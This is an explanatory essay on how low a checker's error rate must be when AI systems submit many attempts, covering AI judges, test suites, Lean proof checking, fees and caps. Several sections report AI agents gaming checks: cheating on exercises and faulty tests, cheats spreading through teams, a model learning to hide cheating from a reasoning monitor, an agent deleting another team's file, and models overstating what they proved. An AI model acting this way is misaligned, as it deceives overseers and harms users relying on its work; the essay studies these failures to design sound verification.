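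Real judges come close to this. Iyengar used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to 500 competition problems and eight AI judges' verdicts on them. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of all wrong answers, and a majority vote of nine such calls accepted 53.4%. The majority vote also raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of problems the system solved hardly changed.

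On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the checker accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones with nine calls instead of one. The system's success rose by 4.8 percentage points when it had 64 candidates to choose from. In *Heimdall* (2025), a verifier model checked answers to problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, up to 64 times each, and majority voting reduced both false accepts and false rejections.

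Average error rates can mislead a developer predicting which of these cases applies. On GPQA, the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast that used one average rate for all questions gave a gain of 10 points from the extra calls, about twice the real gain. When Iyengar used each question's own rates from a small labelled sample, the forecast gain was 4.6 points.

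### AI graders of mathematical proofs

A proof written in ordinary language has no test suite, so AI graders matter most for such proofs, and their mistakes are hardest to find there. Nie and colleagues tested graders on proofs whose correctness was already known, and let them reject at most 5% of the valid ones. They used models too weak to solve many of the problems, such as gpt-oss-120b, to imitate research beyond the best current models.

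With repeated votes, this model still accepted 62% of the invalid proofs on a set of 100 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students, and 64% on a set of research-level problems called FirstProof-Eval. The rejection rate for invalid proofs levelled off as the researchers added votes. More votes give a better estimate of how likely the grader is to reject a particular proof, but they don't help catch an invalid proof that the grader is unlikely to reject.

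Nie and colleagues got better results by changing the model's task. Their method, OSVerify, first searches the whole proof and smaller parts of it for possible errors, then examines each suspected error separately to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They also trained a version of the second step on labelled errors. The table gives f at the 5% limit on false rejections, and the number of accepted proofs an expert would read for each valid one if 10% of the proofs were valid.

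| Grader | f, Putnam problems | Proofs read per valid one | f, FirstProof-Eval | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes | 62% | 6.8 | 64% | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 30% | 3.8 | 42% | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with training | 10% | 2.0 | 38% | 4.6 |

The training did not include the research problems and helped much less on them. Even the best of these graders accepts more than a third of invalid research-level proofs, so an expert would receive hundreds of invalid proofs from a thousand samples.

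Stronger models grade proofs better, but they had not caught up with experts in a study of 20 models, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). Ospanov, Feng and colleagues made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors, such as a theorem used without justification, in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded each one from 0 to 7. Their grades were identical 58% of the time and within one point 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large differences more, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. None of the models agreed with the expert grades that closely.

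People find it easier to judge whether a proof is correct than to give it partial credit. Human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) judged AI-written proofs only as correct or not, and marked fewer than 3% as uncertain. Human judgments are therefore a fairly reliable reference for measuring f when a grader only has to accept or reject, and less reliable when it gives partial credit.

A grader may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined ProofGrader, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model. Its scores were more than a point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than a point too low in 12.2%. It erred most often on solutions written by o3, getting 28.9% of them wrong. One common mistake was to treat a fatal gap as a missing explanation and award partial credit. If a model approves a false step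 because of the same misunderstanding that led it to write the step, asking it again will not remove the error.

Judges from different companies can also share a mistake. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, contains some problems whose statements are false. Some solvers "proved" a false statement by inventing algebraic facts, such as that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which they do not. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another problem, one direction of an equivalence was false, and judges took marks off solvers who pointed this out. A false statement has no valid proof, so p is zero for the requested proof, and a vote among several judges would not have helped.

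### Programs that pass the tests

Test suites give the same verdict each time, so every wrong program that passes is a persistent error. The usual response is to add tests or another checker, but these may also reject correct programs. Iyengar examined this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that agents try to fix by changing the code. One agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct.

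With a single attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. This fell to 25.1% when the system submitted a patch only if the model's estimate was at least 50%, because the checker rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and the agent had no other patch to submit. Iyengar's method used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four onwards. The checker was also more lenient on easy issues, so a rate measured on a mixture of issues does not give f for the hard ones.

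Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises that an agent passes by submitting a secret string. With ordinary instructions, agents passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for example, counted as cheating. About 37% of the passes were therefore not genuine, and the automatic check accepted about 21% of the runs that did not honestly solve the task. Explicitly prohibiting cheating and threatening failure reduced its frequency from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the check had not changed.

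An AI judge that reads the code may catch what tests miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming tasks in which agents could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. It compared three detectors with human review: extra tests that the agents had not seen, an AI judge, and a search for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little. But a program that misses a rare case through an ordinary bug has no suspicious code for a judge to find, and HumanEval's weak tests let many such programs through.

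### Choosing the highest score

Many systems submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of picking at random from those that pass. This can work better, because candidates with higher scores are often more likely to be correct. But with enough candidates, the result depends entirely on whether correct or incorrect answers get the highest scores.

Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct and score 9 out of 10, and that 0.5% are wrong but exploit a flaw in the scoring model and get 10. All the others score lower. If the system samples N candidates independently and submits the one with the highest score, its answer is correct when at least one candidate is correct and none is an exploit, which happens with probability 0.995^N − 0.895^N.

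| Candidates N | Submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 29 | 82% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

The average score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but the success rate falls after 29 candidates. A test with ten or thirty candidates would not reveal the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and then optimized language models against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This happened both when they picked the best of many samples and when they trained on the score.

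Recent results vary widely by subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines several judges and reward models. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on the 500 competition problems, compared with about 81% for a system that relied on the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, selecting by the same score was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

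Training against a checker is riskier than selection, because the model learns to produce more of whatever passes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an example that Baker and colleagues reported in 2025. A monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. A value of f measured before this training would have been far too low afterwards.

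### When one cheat leads to another

The calculations so far mostly treat candidates for one problem as independent, but agents that work in teams read one another's code. Vaid tested the effect of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

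On such a problem, c is zero for the automatic tests. Any program that passes all of them does so by cheating, so every accepted answer is wrong, however good the agents are.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record (70% against 32%). These figures come mainly from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

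Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, a false-accept rate of about 0.6% for cheats of this kind, though a sample this small is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Of the 172 agents that worked after seeing a cheat, 59 (34%) cheated themselves, even though the reviewer had nearly always rejected the cheat they saw. The 34% is how often these agents submitted wrong work, which is separate from the reviewer's false-accept rate.

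Contagion matters even with a reviewer that good. If each agent in a team of 16 cheats independently 7% of the time, the team submits about one cheat, and the chance that the reviewer approves one is about 0.65%. If an accepted cheat spreads to 94% of the agents, the team submits about 15, and the chance rises to about 8%. That assumes the reviewer judges each cheat independently. If the cheats share an idea that the reviewer doesn't recognize, it might approve all of them.

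The union bound has to use each attempt's actual chance of a false acceptance, as with the verifier that kept its rows fixed and secret. Once the cheat has spread, an estimate based on the 7% from agents working alone is too low by a factor of 13.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the experiments do not show how often such a chain starts in ordinary work. But 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, when their team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

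### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, reports a similar measure for 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Cheating here includes harmful shortcuts as well as false answers. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

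These rates describe how often the prover cheats, while f describes how the checker responds to a given kind of wrong answer. The share of runs that end in an accepted cheat is the cheating rate multiplied by the share of cheats that the checker accepts. If a checker missed 1 cheat in 172, as Vaid's reviewer did, a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would get a cheat accepted about once in 21,500 runs, and one that cheats in 62.8% of runs would do so about once in 270. If the checker accepted every cheat, the figures would be one in 125 and almost two in three. This calculation is only an illustration, because the cheating rates and the miss rate come from different tasks.

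The rates are uncertain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times, and that the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one cheat would be 70% at the lower end and over 99.9% at the upper.

Imperfect detection of cheating adds another error. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations and tested the monitor on cases that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. If the true cheating rate is 5%, a monitor that catches 80% of cheats and raises no false alarms would give a measured rate of 4%.

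An average over scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A 0.8% average across the 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. In the first case, a company that runs the model 100 times on one scenario has a 55% chance of seeing at least one cheat. In the second, it will almost certainly see one if its work resembles the scenario where the model cheats, and none otherwise.

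## Choosing an error rate for AI-written work

The union bound lets a designer work out in three steps how low a checker's error rate must be when an AI writes many candidates.

1. Count every attempt N that the checker will face, across all problems, agents, accounts and restarts. Candidates that a prover tests on a private copy of the checker count too.
2. Choose δ, the highest acceptable chance that the checker accepts anything false in all that time.
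3. Use a checker whose soundness error ε is at most δ/N.

For example, a company that runs 1,000 agents, each producing 100 candidates a day, makes 36.5 million attempts in a year, or about 2^25. If it will tolerate a one-in-a-million risk of a false acceptance over the year, each attempt may have a soundness error of at most about 2^-45. A designer who can't predict the number of attempts can give each successive attempt a smaller share of the error budget, which works even for an unlimited run.

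The right δ depends on how much damage a false acceptance could do. One in a million might suit a blockchain that holds deposits. For drafts that a person will read anyway, a few false acceptances may do little harm, and the designer can budget for their expected number, which is at most Nε. The table uses δ = one in a million.

| Attempts N | Largest acceptable ε | Bits | Wrong candidates to test without one acceptance |
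|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 30 | 3 billion |
| 1 million | 10^-12 | 40 | 3 trillion |
| 1 billion | 10^-15 | 50 | 3 quadrillion |
| 1 trillion | 10^-18 | 60 | 3 quintillion |

Testing can't establish error rates this small, as the last column shows, so they have to come from a theorem. A tester who runs n wrong candidates and sees no acceptance can be 95% confident that the false-accept rate f is below about 3/n. Supporting even the first row would take three billion candidates already known to be wrong, and the result would hold only for candidates from the same source.

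For a checker with f = 1%, a single wrong candidate uses ten thousand times the whole budget. If the checker's mistakes were independent from run to run, five runs per candidate would be enough for the first row and nine for the last. Persistent errors rule this out, because repeated runs don't catch a wrong candidate that the checker accepts every time.

### The price of a sample and the price of a hash

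Proof systems need 100 bits or more, while no row of the table requires more than 60, because hashes cost far less than model samples. In *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026), three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 shortened existing computer-checked proofs on a model budget of $3 per problem. At Bitcoin mining prices, $3 would buy about 10^19 hashes, or 2^63, assuming chips for the proof system's hash are as efficient as Bitcoin mining chips.

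The next table counts an attempt as either a whole $3 session or a single sample at an assumed price of one cent.

| Money spent | Hashes | Samples at one cent | Sessions at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2^71 | 2^17 | 2^8 |
| $1 million | 2^81 | 2^27 | 2^18 |
| $1 billion | 2^91 | 2^37 | 2^28 |

A prover that spends a billion dollars on one-cent samples and submits them all to a proof system with 100 bits of security has about a 2^-63 chance of getting a false claim accepted. The designer doesn't need a separate allowance for AI, because turning each new candidate into a challenge takes at least one hash, and the hash budget already covers that hash. The soundness error also applies to every prover, whether a person, a script or a language model wrote the candidate.

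Against a checker with f = 1%, the same prover needs about a hundred wrong candidates to get its first false acceptance. Those candidates cost $1 in total at one cent each, or $300 if each takes a full session.

Some attempts cost far less than a model sample. Before calling any model, Chen's program tried eight families of simple text edits on each proof and kept an edit only if the proof checker accepted the result and the score rose. These edits alone raised the mean score on 47 problems from 33.2 to 39.8. A prover could make similar edits to a rejected answer until a fallible checker accepted one, so a designer who counts only model calls will underestimate N. Proof systems can tolerate these extra attempts. Even at a millionth of a cent per edit, a billion dollars would buy only about 2^56 edits, which would give a cheating prover about a 2^-44 chance of success against 100-bit soundness.

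### When one flaw makes every attempt succeed

The budget assumes that ε is correct. If the checker has a flaw, or if the mathematics behind it fails, a prover that finds the weakness succeeds on every attempt and the number of attempts no longer matters. A designer can allow for this with a second term. If β is the chance that such a flaw exists and that some prover finds it, the total risk is at most

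β + Nε.

Suppose β is one in a thousand. With a million attempts and ε = 2^-40, the second term is about one in a million, so twenty more bits of soundness would reduce the total by less than 0.1%. The designer would do better to reduce β, for instance by requiring two proofs that rest on different mathematics.

Nobody can calculate β, and it can rise as provers improve. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

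### What a proof checker leaves to chance

The strongest remedy for retries is to require a proof that a computer can check step by step. Lean, the most widely used system for AI-written proofs, is a programming language that can also express mathematical statements and proofs. A small component called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules.

The kernel uses no randomness, so resubmitting a rejected proof gets the same rejection. A test suite that uses no randomness also repeats its verdicts, but it accepts some wrong programs. If the kernel is correct and its logic is consistent, no file can make it accept a false statement, so the chance of a false acceptance is zero however many attempts the prover makes.

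Developers can therefore let a model try as often as they can afford. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* describes three rounds on PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems written in Lean. The company spent up to $100 per problem in the first round, then up to $300 and $1,000 on the problems that remained. The last round solved 31 of the 35 problems still open. Those proofs took more attempts than the earlier ones but are no more likely to be wrong.

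Changing the form of the answer can have the same effect. SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* asks whether one algebraic law implies another for every magma, a set with a single operation that combines two elements. In the contest's first stage, models answered yes or no, so a guess was right about half the time if the two answers were equally common. In the second stage, an answer earns nothing unless a "yes" comes with a Lean proof or a "no" with a finite counterexample. For example, the law x = x·x does not imply x = x·y. If the elements are 0 and 1 and x·y equals y, the first law holds because 0·0 = 0 and 1·1 = 1, but the second fails because 0·1 = 1.

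The remaining risks are that the kernel has a bug and that the statement doesn't mean what was intended. A kernel bug can be severe, because a prover that gets one contradiction accepted can use it to prove any other statement.

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an agent might look for a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen no agent try this unless asked to.

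Lean's developers recommend exporting each proof and running it through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, now covers 36 checkers. But they all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all.

Breitner first tried to build a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner's later checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. The proof is needed only once, and it covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes. It assumes set theory, which nearly all mathematicians already rely on.

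A wrong statement is harder to rule out, because a kernel can't check whether the statement matches what its author meant. Logical Intelligence's prover had both the English text and the Lean version of each contest problem, and across the three rounds it corrected errors in the Lean versions of 27 problems. A prover that is allowed to correct statements could also weaken them, so someone has to review each change.

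Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, compared two ways of checking the proofs in statistics papers. In one, a language model worked directly with Lean and reported as proved some statements that were narrower than the paper's. In the other, separate agents wrote and reviewed, and the software compared each statement with the paper before any agent proved it, then fingerprinted the statement so that later changes would show. This second system never claimed more than its Lean evidence supported. It also found the known error in each of three published papers, working from versions that predated the corrections.

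The same problem affects programs. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The program passed its tests, and a formal proof would not have caught the problem either if the specification had left out storage. When the specification is right, proofs can cover real software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

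### An open contest with a fixed statement

In the better.codes contest, which the Ethereum Foundation opened in August 2026, a verifier accepts unlimited attempts from strangers' AI agents. The goal is to raise the proven security of koalaIRS12, a problem about Reed–Solomon codes with fixed parameters, to 128 bits. Progress would help close the gap between the proven and conjectured security of STARKs.

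According to the Ethereum Foundation, the contest organisers fix the theorem statement, the parameters and the checking software. A participant copies the public repository, and the agent may write only in a designated part of it. The agent tries to raise the proven lower bound on soundness, scored in bits. When it submits a proof, one program checks that the theorem matches the fixed statement exactly, and the Lean kernel checks the proof.

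Suppose an agent submits 10,000 files. The kernel rejects some because their arguments have gaps, and the comparison rejects others because they prove an easier theorem under the right name. Still others are valid but don't improve the current bound, so they score nothing. None of these files uses up any error budget, and the organisers use only computing time to check them.

The comparison program is essential here because the agent writes the file that contains the theorem. An example on Lean's package site shows how to separate the parts. The solver owns the proof files but should not edit the file that contains the benchmark's statement. Another fixed file specifies which theorem the comparison program should check. The comparison runs in a sandbox on an exported text version of the proof, using Comparator, a judge that Lean's website lists among the launches of June 2026.

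Accepted proofs go into the public repository, along with new lemmas, techniques and results showing that an approach can't work. Other agents can read the submission notes and build on them. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through a team by way of a shared record. Sharing is much safer when the record contains only proofs that the kernel has accepted, because any lemma an agent copies is true.

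The organisers still depend on the fixed statement being correct. If the Lean definition of soundness accidentally allowed a degenerate case, thousands of agents rewarded for higher bounds would be likely to find it, and every proof that used it would pass. The error would also matter outside the contest if designers relied on those bounds to remove queries from a deployed system. But the statement is short enough for experts to study, and one review covers all later submissions.

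### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

The Lean community certified it the next day, using four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof. The post was about OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The post warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had run them systematically.

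The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the result for each criterion.

1. The statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof matches it exactly.
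4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a typical detail to check. The zeta function has no finite value there, but a function in Lean must return some value at every point.

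Sutherland (2026) published the individual checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out a proof that assumed its conclusion. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, because an altered library could change what the statement means.

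An independent checker called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads to accept the whole proof, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Both worked from the exported file, which contains only data and so can't interfere with a checker. Malicious Lean source might, because Lean source can run programs while it compiles.

A few checks failed at first. Older versions of con-leche and of a related verified checker, con-ron, declined the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. These are failures of completeness, not soundness, so retrying with a newer version or a higher limit adds no risk as long as the new settings don't loosen the rules.

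Because the kernel checked this proof, nobody had to find out how many failed proofs Claude had written before it. If an AI judge had checked it instead, how far anyone could trust the result would have depended on that number.

### Fresh tests and independent judges

Much AI-written work has no formal statement, so a designer has to reduce f by other means. One option is to draw new random test inputs for every submission, which stops a prover from learning a fixed set of tests through repeated rejections. This also gives a bound because, as in the row check, a program that is wrong on a fraction d of the inputs passes t random tests with probability (1 − d)^t. For d = 1%, about 2,760 tests reduce this to 2^-40.

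The designer needs a trusted way to compute the right answers, such as a slow but simple program. The bound also depends on d, the fraction of inputs on which the program is wrong. A program that is wrong on one input in a million needs about 28 million tests to reach the same 2^-40, and a program with a hidden trigger that fails on a single input will pass almost any number of tests. An ordinary program has no encoding like a STARK's to spread one error over most of its inputs.

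New problems work similarly for testing a model's ability. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve problems from their own research. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* quotes one of them saying the problems can't be in any model's training data. Each set can be used only once, since later models may train on the solutions, so experts must keep writing new problems.

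Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Two judges with f = 1% would both accept one wrong candidate in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Iyengar's eight judges were far from independent. A third of the wrong answers received at least six acceptances, compared with the roughly 15% expected from eight independent judges with the same average error rate. A designer should therefore measure how often all the judges accept the same wrong answer, because multiplying their separate error rates gives too low a figure.

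### Fees and caps

A fee adds a cost to each online attempt, much as a proof-of-work puzzle adds computation to each offline one. With a fee F and a false-accept rate f, a cheating prover pays F/f on average for one success. A $10 fee and a 1% false-accept rate make that average $1,000. At a false-accept rate of 2^-40, even a one-cent fee would make it about $11 billion.

A verifier that charges for every submission charges honest provers too. If it charges only for rejections and accepts 90% of correct candidates, an honest prover pays for an average of one rejection per nine acceptances. A cheating prover whose candidates pass 1% of the time pays for an average of 99 rejections per success, about 900 times as much. If the verifier never rejects correct work, as in most proof systems, honest provers pay nothing.

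Submission fees don't protect against persistent errors, where the checker accepts the same wrong answer every time. Once a prover has found such an answer, it needs no further attempts. A prover with its own copy of the checker, or a similar AI judge, can search for one privately and pay for a single submission.

A cap on attempts limits N directly but saves few bits. Cutting the attempts per account from 1,000 to 24 raises the required ε by a factor of about 42, or 5.4 bits. With f = 1%, a prover that submits 24 wrong answers still has a 21% chance that at least one is accepted.

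On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out new practices for authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

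Rejected submissions count toward the submission limit, according to Avasthi (2026). That is the right rule for an error budget because it limits attempts, not just successes. But according to the astronomy blog In the Dark (2026), the limit applies only to the submitter and not to the other authors, so large collaborations will probably get around it by having different members submit.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server received a record 42,152 submissions in October. Under a cap of two each, that requires at least 21,076 submitters, so the total can still be very large. One month's figures don't show how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

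Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the time of volunteer moderators, when researchers with AI tools can go from question to result in days. The objection is stronger because the server's moderators do not check papers for correctness as a journal's referees would, so the cap protects their time but does little to reduce the share of papers that are wrong. A verifier with a sound check that takes little effort would have much less need for a cap.

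### Models that prove their own answers

Some researchers want to give a model's answers the kind of guarantee that proof systems have. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier asks follow-up questions over several rounds, and its soundness error is at most s, whatever the original question.

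In a simple case, a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so none can be larger than 6. A wrong answer can't pass, however many times the model tries. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its results.

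The guarantee holds only if a person writes a verifier for one particular task and proves its soundness, and the verifier takes less work than solving the task. The model's correctness is guaranteed only on average. If the verifier accepts its answers with probability β over some distribution of questions, the answers are correct with probability at least β − s. On hard questions, the model may fail to produce a proof the verifier accepts.

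When the verifier rejects, Amit and colleagues suggest asking the model again or finding a better one. The table of error rates applies directly to these retries, with s in place of ε. With s = 2^-40, a user could ask a thousand times and still have a less than one in a billion chance of accepting a wrong answer.

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. One shows the model records of successful exchanges with the verifier. The other lets the model interact with the verifier and updates the model only when the verifier accepts, so the model must already succeed sometimes. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, training on a checker's verdict taught the model to hide its cheating. If the soundness error s is small enough, training has almost no accepted wrong answers to reward. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as a special case of the same idea.

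Writing a verifier by hand is practical for common divisors and possible in principle for a very wide range of computations, but nobody can write one that decides whether an essay is fair or a business plan is sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that learn their task. These could cover more kinds of work, but they do not come with a proven bound on soundness error that holds for all provers.

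*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as the verifier, who questions a model about an answer it has already given. Earlier guarantees for this setting assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. A tired reviewer may miss the same gap in every round, in which case more questions reduce the error no more than rerunning an AI judge does. The paper also classifies each earlier guarantee by whether it limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over a set of tasks. Only a guarantee that covers every prover strategy can supply the ε in δ/N.
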